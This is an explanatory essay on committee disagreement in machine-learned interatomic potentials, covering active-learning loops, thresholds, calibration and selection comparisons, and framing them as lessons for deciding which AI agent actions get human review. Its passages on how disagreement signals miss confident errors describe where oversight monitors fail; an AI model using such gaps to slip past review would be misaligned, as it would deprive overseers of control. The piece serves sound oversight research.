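# Ensemble disagreement as a trigger for oversight: lessons from machine-learned interatomic potentials

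## Interatomic potentials, reference calculations and committees of models

Ensemble disagreement is the spread among several models' predictions for the same input. Materials scientists use it to decide when a fast simulation of atoms needs a slow, trusted calculation. People who oversee AI systems must similarly decide which actions to review, since an AI system can take far more than any human can look at. Materials scientists have the advantage that they can check a doubtful prediction against a reference calculation, as long as the group of atoms is small enough.

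### What a potential predicts

An interatomic potential is a fast model that predicts the energy of a configuration of atoms and the force on each atom. A configuration is a list of atoms with their elements and positions. A simulation program uses the predicted forces to move every atom a tiny distance, calls the potential again on the new configuration, and repeats. Researchers use this method, called molecular dynamics, to simulate processes such as a metal cracking or a liquid freezing.

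Most learned potentials build the total energy from one contribution per atom:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

Each contribution depends on the neighbours within a cutoff distance, often around five ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The force on atom i is the negative gradient of the total energy with respect to that atom's position:

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

The force on an atom points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, and its size is how steeply the energy falls in that direction. Writing the energy as a sum over atoms also limits the computation needed. An atom in a large block has no more neighbours than an atom in a small one, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026), learned potentials became usable for solids and liquids only when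 Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello adopted this decomposition in 2007.

The energies and forces for training come from reference calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a configuration's energy from its electron density. DFT starts from quantum mechanics and needs no training examples, but it is still an approximation. Husistein and Reiher (2026), in *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, point out that nobody knows the exact form of one of its ingredients, the exchange-correlation functional, and that the approximations used in its place are often heavily parametrised. "Error" in this field therefore nearly always means the difference from DFT's values rather than from the true values.

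DFT is too slow for long simulations. Husistein and Reiher timed single optimisation steps on naphthalene, a molecule of 18 atoms. DFT took about 29 seconds per step, while nine learned potentials took between 29 and 471 milliseconds on the same processor. Simulations of solids commonly advance by one femtosecond at a time, so a nanosecond takes a million steps. At those speeds, simulating a nanosecond of naphthalene would take eleven months with DFT and about eight hours with the fastest potential. The computing time for conventional DFT also grows with the cube of system size, so a system with ten times as many atoms takes a thousand times as long. Tan, Jasperson and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials*, put the limit for routinely checking a simulation against DFT at a few thousand atoms, and the block of copper they simulated had more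 than 800,000.

That copper study also shows how a potential can fail. A learned potential is a long formula with fitted numbers, and it returns an energy for any configuration, including one that resembles nothing in the training data. The output doesn't show whether the configuration was familiar. Tan, Jasperson and colleagues used an off-the-shelf potential from the NequIP family, which does well on copper near equilibrium, where atoms sit close to their resting places. It predicts a lattice spacing within 0.3% of the measured value. But its intrinsic stacking-fault energy, the extra energy from leaving one plane of atoms slipped out of its regular position, is 6.4 millijoules per square metre, compared with 39 from DFT and 45 from experiment.

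Copper deforms by such slips, so the error matters whenever a simulation puts the metal under load. In 72 simulated fatigue tests with the learned potential, a small crack closed completely 31 times. With an older, hand-built potential that gets the fault energy about right, it did so 6 times. No warning appeared in either set of simulations. Nobody can run these tests with DFT, so the second figure isn't ground truth either, but the learned potential's error in the fault energy is good reason to distrust the first.

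### Three sources of error

A potential may predict a force incorrectly because the label it was trained on was wrong (label noise), because the training data contained nothing similar (lack of data), or because the model cannot produce the right answer (misspecification).

In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured the noise in DFT labels by taking 1,000 configurations from each of four public datasets and recomputing the forces with the same kind of DFT at tighter numerical settings. The typical discrepancy ranged from 1.7 meV/Å in one dataset to 33.2 meV/Å in another (a meV/Å is a thousandth of an electronvolt per ångström, the usual unit of force at this scale). General-purpose potentials can have force errors as low as 10 meV/Å, so the labels in the worst dataset are off by more than a good potential should be. Because repeating a calculation with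 the same settings gives the same error, many researchers treat DFT labels as noise-free. This is reasonable for carefully converged data but wrong for some of the datasets in use.

The effect of missing training data is clearest at high pressure. De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, tested five published potentials on compressed crystals. At 25 gigapascals, their errors were all between 56 and 68 meV per atom. At 150 gigapascals, the errors ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom, while a new potential whose training data included high-pressure configurations had an error of 21. The new potential also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. However, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, had already improved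 existing potentials by training them further on high-pressure configurations, so this sort of error can be corrected with more data of the right kind.

More data does not cure misspecification, the case in which no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the truth. The simplest example is a straight line fitted to a curve. A million extra points on the curve will determine the line's slope very precisely, but the line still won't match the curve. Misspecification is common because people choose smaller, simpler potentials for speed. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, argue that it is now the dominant source of uncertainty in many practical settings, ahead of lack of data. Their test case was a potential for tungsten, trained on 7,000 energies and more than 120,000 force components, far more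 values than the model had adjustable parameters. Standard uncertainty methods often miss this kind of error, as Simmons and Kermode (2026) also observe in *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification*, because with enough data the fits nearly all agree, even though they are wrong.

### Committees and disagreement

The five potentials under pressure suggest a way to detect unreliable predictions without running DFT. The potentials were about equally accurate where they had relevant data, but beyond it their errors differed by a factor of thirteen, so their predictions differed too. Anyone who had run all five on the same structures would have seen them disagree.

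A committee, also called an ensemble, does this on purpose. The usual recipe, which Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026) describe in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, takes three to eight models and starts the training of each from different random numbers, or gives each a different part of the data. Where training examples are dense, they leave the models little freedom, and the predictions nearly coincide. Elsewhere each model fills the gap in its own way. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the predictions. For S members with predictions y₁ to y_S and mean μ:

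σ = √[ Σ (y_s − μ)² / (S − 1) ]

If the four members of a committee predict forces of 98, 100, 102 and 104, their mean is 101 and their disagreement is 2.6. If they instead predict 50, 90, 110 and 154, the mean is still 101 but the disagreement is 43.

Measuring committee disagreement takes little compute by the standards of the field. Eight copies of the slowest potential in Husistein and Reiher's timings would need under four seconds per step, compared with 29 seconds for DFT, though someone has to train all eight first. Developers of the large general-purpose potentials mostly release a single model, so users who want a committee have to build one.

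In active learning, researchers run the committee through a simulation or a pool of candidates, send the configurations with high disagreement to DFT, and add the results to the training data. The scheme depends on disagreement being a fair proxy for error, but the formula for disagreement doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't include the true value. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* with a dartboard, where a tight cluster of darts can be well away from the bullseye.

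### How to score a warning signal

Researchers use several measures of how well disagreement tracks error, and the same committee can do well on one and badly on another. The table below lists ten invented predictions in order of disagreement. In this example, an error above 100 meV/Å counts as a problem, and the researcher flags any configuration with a disagreement above 50.

| Configuration | Disagreement (meV/Å) | Actual error (meV/Å) | Flagged? | Real problem? |
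|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | no | no |
| B | 15 | 8 | no | no |
| C | 20 | 150 | no | **yes** |
| D | 25 | 30 | no | no |
| E | 30 | 20 | no | no |
| F | 40 | 45 | no | no |
| G | 60 | 35 | yes | no |
| H | 80 | 120 | yes | **yes** |
| I | 90 | 70 | yes | no |
| J | 120 | 200 | yes | **yes** |

Recall is the share of real problems that get flagged. Here it is two out of three, because C is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction with low disagreement, and so isn't flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are real problems, here two out of four. There is a trade-off between the two. If the researcher lowers the threshold to just under 20, recall rises to 100%, but precision falls, because only three of the resulting eight flags are worth a DFT calculation.

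Rank correlation needs no threshold. Spearman's version ranks the ten configurations by disagreement and by error, then measures how well the two orders match, from +1 for a perfect match through 0 for no relation to −1 for a perfect reversal. The correlation for the table is 0.70. Without C it would be 0.93, so a single confident error can lower the correlation substantially in a small sample, though it would have almost no effect in a sample of thousands.

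AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen problem has a higher disagreement than a randomly chosen acceptable prediction. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the signal is no better than chance. The table has three problems and seven acceptable predictions, which makes 21 pairs. The problem has the higher disagreement in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. Somebody still has to decide how large an error counts as a problem. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, tried several cut-offs on their data and found that the choice made little difference.

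Calibration is how well the size of the stated uncertainty matches the size of the actual errors. If errors follow a bell curve and the disagreement accurately estimates their standard deviation, about 68% of errors should be no larger than the corresponding disagreement. In the table only four of ten are, so this committee is overconfident. Multiplying every disagreement by 1.3 raises the count to seven but doesn't change the order of the configurations. The rank correlation and AUROC stay at 0.70 and 0.71, and C still ranks near the bottom by disagreement. A committee can be well calibrated on average and still be useless for finding the worst cases, or the reverse.

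Precision also depends on how common problems are, which matters a good deal when they are rare. The flag in the table marks two thirds of the problems and two sevenths of everything else. If those rates stayed the same but one configuration in a thousand were a real problem, instead of three in ten, recall and AUROC would not change, but precision would fall to about one real problem in every 430 flags.

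### The same structure in AI oversight

The same arrangement can apply outside atomistic simulation. A fast system acts, a trusted check takes too much effort or compute to run every time, and an easily obtained signal is used to choose when to run it. The trusted check can be a human specialist's review instead of a calculation. In *MLIP Detective*, a system from the Japanese company Preferred Networks (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looks for hidden faults in published potentials. The agent proposes ways a potential might fail, tests each idea with a simulation that needs little compute, and passes the few that look worst to a human specialist.

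Language models already have signals of this general kind. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its response, and lists what a system can do with the estimate: decline to answer, ask the user to clarify, or spend longer on the reasoning. Another option is to hand the case to a person.

A potential approximates the solutions to equations that physicists know in full but need a lot of computation to solve, as Lysogorskiy and colleagues stress. The comparison with AI agents might fail here, because no equation settles whether an agent should have deleted a file or sent an email. The human reviewer who takes the place of DFT is slow, costly and sometimes wrong. The models on an AI committee may also be far more alike than the potentials on a committee, or less alike. Could disagreement between AI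 models still decide which behaviour a human should review, and which parts of the materials scientists' method would carry over?

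## How committee disagreement selects new training data

The practice of requesting labels where models disagree comes from learning theory. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, which trains several models on the same labelled examples, finds an input on which their predictions differ, and asks a teacher to label it. One of their test problems was a game in which a learner has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the teacher says only whether it is higher or lower than each guess. Suppose the answers so far place the number between 0.4 and 0.6. Every model that fits those answers makes the same prediction for 0.1 and for 0.9, so asking about either would add no information. But models that put the number at 0.45 and 0.55 disagree about 0.5, and asking about 0.5 halves the remaining range. Seung and colleagues showed that in problems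 like this the error falls exponentially with the number of questions. It falls far more slowly with random questions, because more and more of them land where the models already agree.

The guessing game is easier than materials science because its labels are always correct and some setting of the model's parameters matches the truth exactly. DFT labels contain noise and many potentials are misspecified, so we should not expect exponential gains in materials science.

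Chepkasov and colleagues name a 2012 paper by Nongnuch Artrith and Jörg Behler as an early use of disagreement to select training data for interatomic potentials. Researchers at first did much of the work by hand, comparing two neural networks and adding configurations to the training set themselves, as Schran, Brezina and Marsalek (2020) recount in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning*. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2018) then automated the whole cycle as DP-GEN (Deep Potential Generator), described in *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation*.

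### The loop, step by step

A year later Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, released the software and described a run on copper in enough detail to follow.

The run started from DFT calculations on slightly distorted copper crystals, which were enough to train four rough potentials. Simulations driven by these potentials then generated new configurations. The researchers worked upwards through four temperature bands spanning 50 kelvin to twice copper's melting point, at eight pressures between 1 and 50,000 bar. The first round in each band had 600 simulations of 2 picoseconds and the last had 2,400 of 6 picoseconds, so the potentials were trained on data from short simulations before they were used for long ones. Snapshots saved every 0.02 picoseconds gave 25 million configurations in all.

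Scoring them took no DFT. All four potentials predict the force on every atom of a snapshot, and the software computes the disagreement:

ε = max_i √[ (1/S) Σ_s |F_s,i − F̄_i|² ]

Here F_s,i is the force that member s predicts for atom i, F̄_i is the average over the S members, and max_i picks the atom with the largest value. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues say they prefer forces to energies because a configuration has only one energy, which can look accurate even when the prediction around a single atom is badly off. They take the maximum over atoms for the same reason. If the members disagree by 1 eV/Å about one atom in a hundred and not at all about the rest, the average disagreement is only 0.01 eV/Å.

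Snapshots with a disagreement between 0.05 and 0.20 eV/Å became candidates for labelling. If one bulk crystal structure produced more than 300 candidates in a round, the software picked 300 at random. The energies and forces of the selected snapshots were calculated with DFT and added to the training data. Four potentials were then trained on the enlarged set, and the next round of simulations began. After 48 rounds, 7,646 configurations had been labelled, 0.03% of those explored. The final potential gives a stacking-fault energy of 36 millijoules per square metre, compared with 38 from the same group's DFT calculations and 6.4 from the off-the-shelf copper potential in the fatigue simulations.

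Researchers have no common rule for when to stop adding training data. *Deep Potentials for Materials Science* (2022) counts a DP-GEN run as converged once the simulations have covered all the relevant configurations. Schran and colleagues tracked the disagreement on newly picked configurations and stopped when it had fallen close to the disagreement on the rest of the pool. Repeated selection of the same configurations was another sign that the pool contained little new information. *Automated discovery of a robust interatomic potential for aluminum* (2020) continued until the simulations required too much computation. A stopping rule based on disagreement can leave errors uncorrected, because the loop also stops when the committee members agree on a wrong answer.

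### A worked example

Suppose four potentials predict 1.00, 1.10, 0.95 and 1.15 eV/Å for the force on one atom along one direction. The mean is 1.05. The four deviations are −0.05, 0.05, −0.10 and 0.10, their squares average 0.00625, and the disagreement is the square root of that, 0.079 eV/Å. (The standard deviation with S − 1 in place of S would be 0.091.)

With a threshold of 0.2, the loop accepts the prediction without running DFT. If DFT would have given 1.60, the loop has missed an error of 0.55, seven times the disagreement. The configuration also never enters the training data, so there is no reason to expect the next committee to predict it better.

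The stricter copper threshold of 0.05 would have made this configuration a candidate for labelling. But if the four predictions had been 1.03, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.07, with the same mean and error, the disagreement would have been 0.016, and the configuration would have passed under either threshold.

### How the members come to differ

DP-GEN's four potentials have the same architecture and training data. They differ only in their random initial parameters, but this is enough to make their predictions diverge where data is scarce.

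Schran and colleagues added a second source of variety by leaving out a small random part of the training set for each member. A related method, the bootstrap, draws as many examples as the dataset contains but allows repeats, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct examples. Two other methods need only one training run. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each prediction, so repeated predictions from one network differ. A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of one network saved at several points during its training.

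A committee can also combine different architectures. In *MP-ALOE*, Kuner, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) used active learning to build a dataset of nearly a million DFT calculations covering 89 elements. Their first committee consisted of three published potentials from other groups: MACE-MP-0, CHGNet and M3GNet. All three had been trained on an older DFT approximation than the new dataset's, which made them slightly wrong for the purpose but still usable for finding structures on which potentials differ. In later rounds, the team trained three MACE models of its own, which differed only in their random splits of the data.

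It is harder to get committee members that differ from one another when using large pretrained potentials, because the members usually all start from the same trained network and only the last stage of training can make them differ. In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026) tried two methods: giving three members the same data in different orders, and bootstrapping the data. Using different orders worked better, though neither method produced a strong committee.

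Committees usually have only a few members, which may be too few. In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) varied the size of a committee for tungsten from 3 to 30 members. The share of configurations it flagged stabilized only at ten members or more. With a smaller committee, the decision to run DFT depends partly on the members' random initializations.

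### Setting the thresholds

In the copper run, DP-GEN discarded configurations on which the potentials disagreed by more than its upper threshold of 0.20 eV/Å. This seems odd at first, because those were the configurations where the predictions were least reliable.

Zhang and colleagues give a physical reason for not labelling configurations with very high disagreement. In early rounds a poor potential drives the simulation and may push two atoms almost on top of each other. This would not happen in real copper, and a better potential would not take the simulation there. A DFT calculation on such a configuration would waste computing time, and the label might make the fit worse for configurations that do occur. The drawback is that a strange but real configuration gets a label only if a later simulation reaches it again and the new committee disagrees about it less. This is tolerable when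 most extreme cases are artefacts of a bad simulation. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions could hardly adopt the same rule, because an action the agent has really taken isn't an artefact.

Users choose both numbers. Under a window of 0.2 to 0.4 eV/Å, the loop accepts the worked example above. Under a window of 1 to 2 eV/Å, it would also accept a configuration on which the members disagree by 0.9 eV/Å. Kuner and colleagues set their thresholds at roughly the errors of MACE-MP-0 on its own test data. They flagged a structure if the standard deviation exceeded any of three limits: 100 meV per atom for the energy, 100 meV/Å for the forces or 100 meV/Å³ for the stress. They raised the thresholds for elements that rarely form bonds, such as the noble gases, and for some that their DFT settings describe poorly, to keep these elements from taking up too much of the dataset.

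In each round of training their water potential, Schran and colleagues selected the ten configurations with the highest disagreement, averaged over atoms, without using a threshold. Ranking fixes the number of DFT calculations in advance, but the configurations left out may still have high disagreement. A threshold limits the disagreement of the structures it leaves out, but it can flag a very large number of others. In each cycle of MP-ALOE, the committee flagged about 500,000 structures, which the team had to thin to 125,000.

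| Project | Members | Selection rule | Candidates | Sent to DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 | largest force disagreement between 0.05 and 0.20 eV/Å | 25 million | 7,646 |
| Water (Schran and colleagues) | 8 | ten highest mean force disagreements per round | 5,000 scored at a time in the first stage | 814 in the final training set |
| MP-ALOE (Kuner and colleagues) | 3 | above 0.1 eV/Å for forces, or a similar limit for energy or stress, then thinned for variety | pool of over 100 million | about 125,000 per cycle |

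Loosening a threshold saves DFT calculations, but it may make the largest errors worse without much change in the average error. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a test by Podryabinkin and Shapeev that used the extrapolation grade, rather than committee disagreement, as the warning signal. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 reduced the number of reference calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error barely changed, but the largest error grew.

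A single threshold may also be wrong for part of the data. Shuang and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold for each model, but they found a case where even this fails. They trained potentials on 30 stretched or compressed tungsten crystals and 30 tungsten nanospheres, then tested them on configurations with defects that were absent from the training data. The committee should have flagged all of these configurations but flagged only 0.076%. The potentials had tiny errors on the deformed crystals and much larger ones on the nanospheres, so a single threshold covering both was far too high for configurations resembling crystals. Disagreement rose and fell with the actual force error in this test, so the failure came from the threshold rather than the disagreement measure.

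### During a simulation, from a pool, or by steering

A researcher can check for disagreement while a simulation is running. In the simplest version, Chepkasov and colleagues explain, the program pauses the simulation when the uncertainty crosses a threshold, labels the current configuration with DFT, retrains the potential and resumes. *Systematic Atomic Structure Datasets for Machine Learning Potentials* (2022) describes a version that again uses the extrapolation grade, but with two limits. The program saves the configuration for labelling and continues if the grade passes the lower limit, and aborts the run if it passes the upper one. The researcher then retrains the potential on the saved configurations and restarts the simulation, repeating this until a full run finishes without an abort. In three test runs on liquid magnesium with deliberately sparse training data, the grade started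 below the lower limit and later crossed it for every potential, and for one it also crossed the upper limit.

Checking during the run keeps the new data relevant to the simulation, but the program has to assess each configuration as it arises. Selecting from a pool lets the program compare candidates, although it takes longer to start because the candidates must exist first. Structures that a committee flags together often resemble each other, so Kuner and colleagues reduced repetition by grouping the flagged structures by similarity and taking a fixed number from each group.

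Neither approach finds configurations that the simulation never reaches. A proton may hop from one side of a molecule to the other so rarely that a simulation of ordinary length contains no hops for the committee to disagree about. In 2023, Kulichenko and colleagues addressed this by adding a force that pushes the simulation towards configurations on which the committee disagrees. Chepkasov and colleagues report that, for acetylacetone, a small molecule with such a proton, half a nanosecond of steered simulation at 350 kelvin contained 90 transfers. An ordinary simulation contained none at that temperature and 48 at 620 kelvin. Zaverkin and colleagues, who used an uncertainty estimate from a single model, extended the steering to the size and shape of the simulated cell. On a flexible porous crystal, their method overtook an established technique that used a hand-picked steering coordinate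 after about 200 configurations.

Steering can also reach the unphysical configurations that DP-GEN discards. To avoid these, Kang and colleagues, another group in the same review, balanced a preference for high uncertainty against a penalty for implausibly high predicted energy. They looked for rare events because their potentials, despite excellent test errors on 112 materials, mispredicted the behavior of about 9% of them when such events occurred. In copper iodide, the potential missed a defect state that should form spontaneously, and in another compound it predicted a stable state that doesn't exist. About 300 extra DFT calculations fixed both faults.

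Simulations can be steered towards new structures without any measure of uncertainty. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Datasets* (2026) compares two active-learning runs on liquid water, each of which collected 115 training configurations over ten rounds. The first run drew them from ordinary simulations, and the second from simulations pushed towards structures unlike those already seen. The second run had lower force errors in every round. The method of generating candidate configurations can therefore matter as much as the rule for choosing among them.

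Schran and colleagues turned the steering round. Once their potential was in use, they added an energy penalty that switches on above a chosen level of disagreement and pushes the simulation back:

E_bias = ½ k (σ_E − σ₀)² when σ_E > σ₀, and zero otherwise

Here σ_E is the committee's disagreement about the total energy, σ₀ is the level at which the penalty begins, and k is the penalty's strength. In a test on a slab of water with a surface, which the first training set had not included, the penalty removed the long tail of very high disagreements and hardly changed the forces on individual atoms. It keeps the simulation within the configurations covered by the committee's training data, as far as disagreement can identify them.

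### What the loop saves

Chepkasov and colleagues reviewed more than seventy studies and found that, for potentials built for one material, active learning often cut the number of reference calculations by an order of magnitude compared with taking training data straight from a long DFT simulation. Using every snapshot from such a simulation is wasteful because successive snapshots are nearly identical.

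The same caution applies to DP-GEN's percentages. In the 2018 work on aluminium, magnesium and their alloys, Zhang and colleagues explored about 650 million configurations and labelled roughly 29,000 of them (0.0044%). Nobody would have labelled all 650 million. The percentage reflects how much less computation it takes to explore a configuration than to label it with DFT, and is little help in estimating how many labels a simpler selection method would have needed.

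The water potential is a better case because its final training set is small in absolute terms, at 814 configurations. Schran and colleagues began with 20 random snapshots from a DFT simulation of liquid water at room temperature. Ten rounds of selection brought the set to 111 configurations and lowered the typical force error from about 60 to about 42 meV/Å. They then used the resulting committee to simulate hot water and ordinary ice, and later water under pressure, a water surface and a dense form of ice. They also simulated the quantum motion of the nuclei. At each stage they used DFT to label only the configurations with the highest disagreement. On 8,000 test configurations, the final force errors were 40 meV/Å with classical nuclei and 52 meV/Å with quantum ones.

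The figure of 814 leaves out the starting simulation, which lasted 300 picoseconds, or 300,000 DFT steps even at one femtosecond per step. The selection rule also doesn't account for all of the committee's accuracy, because averaging eight networks improves accuracy whatever the training data. On the first 111 configurations, single networks had an average error of 48 meV/Å, against 42 for the committee. The expansion to new conditions is more convincing evidence that the rule reduces computation, since the team needed no further DFT simulations for it, only calculations on single configurations.

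Small training sets also make it practical to use more accurate labels. *Machine learning potentials from transfer learning of periodic correlated electronic structure methods* (2022) used a committee of eight, with ordinary DFT as the reference, to assemble sets of 200 water configurations. It then recalculated one of these sets with methods more accurate than DFT, which would take too much computation for tens of thousands of configurations.

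Some of the most striking savings came from methods other than committees. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a potential for silver iodide, based on a statistical model with a built-in uncertainty estimate, that needed 39 DFT calculations and reproduced the sudden jump in the mobility of silver ions near 420 kelvin. They also report a direct comparison for lithium. When the extrapolation grade was used to select configurations, about 50 extra calculations were enough for a long simulation without failures. When configurations were added at fixed intervals, simulations still failed after 1,500 extra calculations. These results support the loop in general but are weaker evidence for using committee disagreement to drive it.

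### Against random, diverse and kernel-based selection

A fair test of selection methods gives each one the same starting model, pool and number of labels, and includes random selection for comparison. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues ran such tests on chemical reactions, where the important configurations, halfway between reactants and products, are scarce. They compared committees with kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two configurations are.

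Their main kernel comes from inside one pretrained potential. It describes a configuration x by how much the predicted energy would change if someone nudged each of 1,920 of the model's parameters:

φ(x) = ∇_θ E_θ(x)

The similarity k(x, x′) is the cosine of the angle between two such lists of numbers, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. This is a neural tangent kernel. A configuration's score is then

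σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k_T(x)ᵀ (K_TT + λI)⁻¹ k_T(x)

where k_T(x) lists the similarities between x and the training configurations, K_TT holds the similarities among those configurations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The second term measures how much of x the training set already covers. With one training configuration and a negligible λ, the score is 1 − k². A candidate with similarity 0.9 to it scores 0.19, and one with similarity 0.2 scores 0.96. No predicted or true energy appears in the score, and it takes only one model.

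The kernel can also compare candidates with each other, so once the method has picked one configuration, near-copies of it no longer score highly. Committee disagreement scores each configuration separately, so the five highest-scoring ones may be almost identical moments of one reaction.

The researchers tested each method on three reaction datasets. They measured how many fewer rounds of labelling it needed than random selection to reach the lowest error that both achieved. The table gives the averages. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) weighs large errors heavily, while mean absolute error (MAE) counts every error in proportion to its size.

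| Rounds saved compared with random selection | Energy RMSE | Force RMSE | Energy MAE | Force MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | 38.1% | 28.3% | 27.2% | 8.3% |
| Committee, energy disagreement | 5.1% | 13.3% | −13.3% | −1.7% |

The committee's negative numbers mean that it needed more rounds than random selection. Its averages also combine widely varying results. For energy RMSE, it needed 28% fewer rounds than random selection on one dataset and 24% more on another.

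In a larger follow-up, *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs*, Varga-Umbrich, Weller-Davies and colleagues (2026) selected from 200,000 configurations of molecules on catalyst surfaces. Committees were the weakest method apart from random selection on every measure, for both familiar and unfamiliar materials. They were also slow because each round required training three members and a separate model for evaluation. On two of the three reaction datasets, however, a committee scored by force disagreement had the lowest final force error. In one case its error was 10% below random selection's, while the best kernel's was 6% below. The committee's results varied more between datasets, though, and its mean absolute errors were worse than random selection's. The researchers suspect that committees pick out outliers, which lowers the largest errors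 without helping with ordinary configurations.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to committees. The committees had three members, all from one pretrained network, whereas the tungsten results suggest using ten or more. Committees trained from scratch did about as well in the earlier paper, so the shared starting point may not be the main problem. The kernels also had an extra step that spread the picks over different kinds of configuration. When Varga-Umbrich and colleagues removed this step in the catalyst test, the kernel method did about as well as random selection. They did not test a committee with the same step added, although MP-ALOE works much like that. The results therefore show that ranking by disagreement alone is a poor way to fill a batch, but they don't show how useful disagreement is when a separate step provides variety.

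*Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026) also supports selecting varied training data. It compared strategies for predicting the formation energies of carbon, silicon, iron and titanium oxides. Selecting for diversity was best or close to best throughout, with an error 10.9% lower for the titanium oxides. Selecting for uncertainty gave moderate gains that depended on the material.

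### The bias of selected data

Active selection deliberately fills the training set with unusual configurations, so the set no longer resembles the configurations the potential will be used on. Chepkasov and colleagues call the result active-learning bias, which can be misleading.

The potential may become worse at ordinary cases. *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports an example from diversity-based selection. With 800 training configurations, energy errors for carbon, silicon and table salt were 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than with random selection, on test data of the same kind as the training data. On a separate test set, however, the forces for carbon were less accurate than with random selection. Replacing a fifth of the selected configurations with less extreme ones from the random pool restored force accuracy, kept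 the energy improvement on that test set and required no extra DFT calculations.

MP-ALOE has a similar profile. Kuner and colleagues compared a potential trained on it with one trained on MatPES, a dataset drawn mostly from near-stable materials at room temperature. In simulations with rising heat and pressure, the MP-ALOE potential completed 91% of the planned steps and the MatPES potential 84%. But the MP-ALOE potential was less accurate on the energies of structures at rest, with an error of 64 meV per atom compared with 48 for MatPES. Part of this difference comes from MP-ALOE's candidate pool, which was mostly hypothetical compounds even before a committee selected from it. A potential trained on both datasets completed 93% of the steps with an energy error of 51 meV per atom, so adding ordinary data again recovered most of the lost accuracy.

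Bias also distorts the measurement of accuracy. Researchers often test a potential on part of the data the loop selected, so the test error measures accuracy on those configurations rather than on the ones that occur in a real simulation. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that this can make a potential seem to generalise better than it does. They cite at least one study in which random selection produced a better potential because the active method had picked extreme or distorted configurations irrelevant to the task.

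The gap at the low-disagreement end of the scale is more serious for anyone who wants to use disagreement as an alarm. Apart from its starting data, the copper run labelled no configurations on which the four potentials agreed to within 0.05 eV/Å. Those configurations were never checked, so nobody can tell from the run's own data how many combined a small disagreement with a large error, as in the worked example. Finding out requires running DFT on predictions that the committee has already accepted.

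## How closely disagreement tracks actual error

Several groups have tested committees by comparing every prediction with a reference calculation, including the predictions a committee would have accepted. Whether their results are good enough depends on how the disagreement is used. It only has to beat random choice to help pick training data, but catching errors requires high recall, which is much harder to achieve.

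Suppose 100 out of 1,000 configurations have large errors, and a researcher has enough computing time to label 50. Choosing at random would find about 5 of the large errors. A signal that finds 15 triples the number found per DFT calculation, so it is well worth using for active learning. But if the researcher uses the same 50 flags as an alarm, 85 of the 100 large errors go undetected. Active learning can tolerate this because the next round brings a new committee and another chance to find them, but in a simulation that nobody checks afterwards, the errors stay in the result.

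### Aluminium, water and benzene

In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) tested committees against both requirements. They compared disagreement with error for single force components (the force on one atom along one direction). Each committee had eight networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

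The test data were deliberately harder than the training data. The aluminium system was a slab with one extra atom on its surface. Its training data covered 300 to 1,000 kelvin, and its hardest test set came from a simulation at 1,500 kelvin. For water and benzene, the training data came from the lowest-energy group of configurations and the test data from the higher-energy groups.

For aluminium and water, errors were about ten times the disagreement. Kahle and Zipoli also calculated how much they would have to multiply the disagreement by to cover 90% of the errors, and to cover all of them.

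| System | Type of potential | Factor covering 90% of errors | Factor covering all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | DeePMD | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | DeePMD | 7.7 | none exists |
| Benzene molecule | NequIP | 1.4 | 8.2 |

If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the disagreement, 90% of them would be within 1.64 times the disagreement. By that standard, disagreement slightly overestimated the benzene committee's errors and underestimated the aluminium committee's by a factor of more than eight. The two tests used different architectures and different chemistry, so either could explain the difference.

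Multiplying the disagreement by a constant cannot make it cover all the errors for water, because some force components had zero disagreement but nonzero error.

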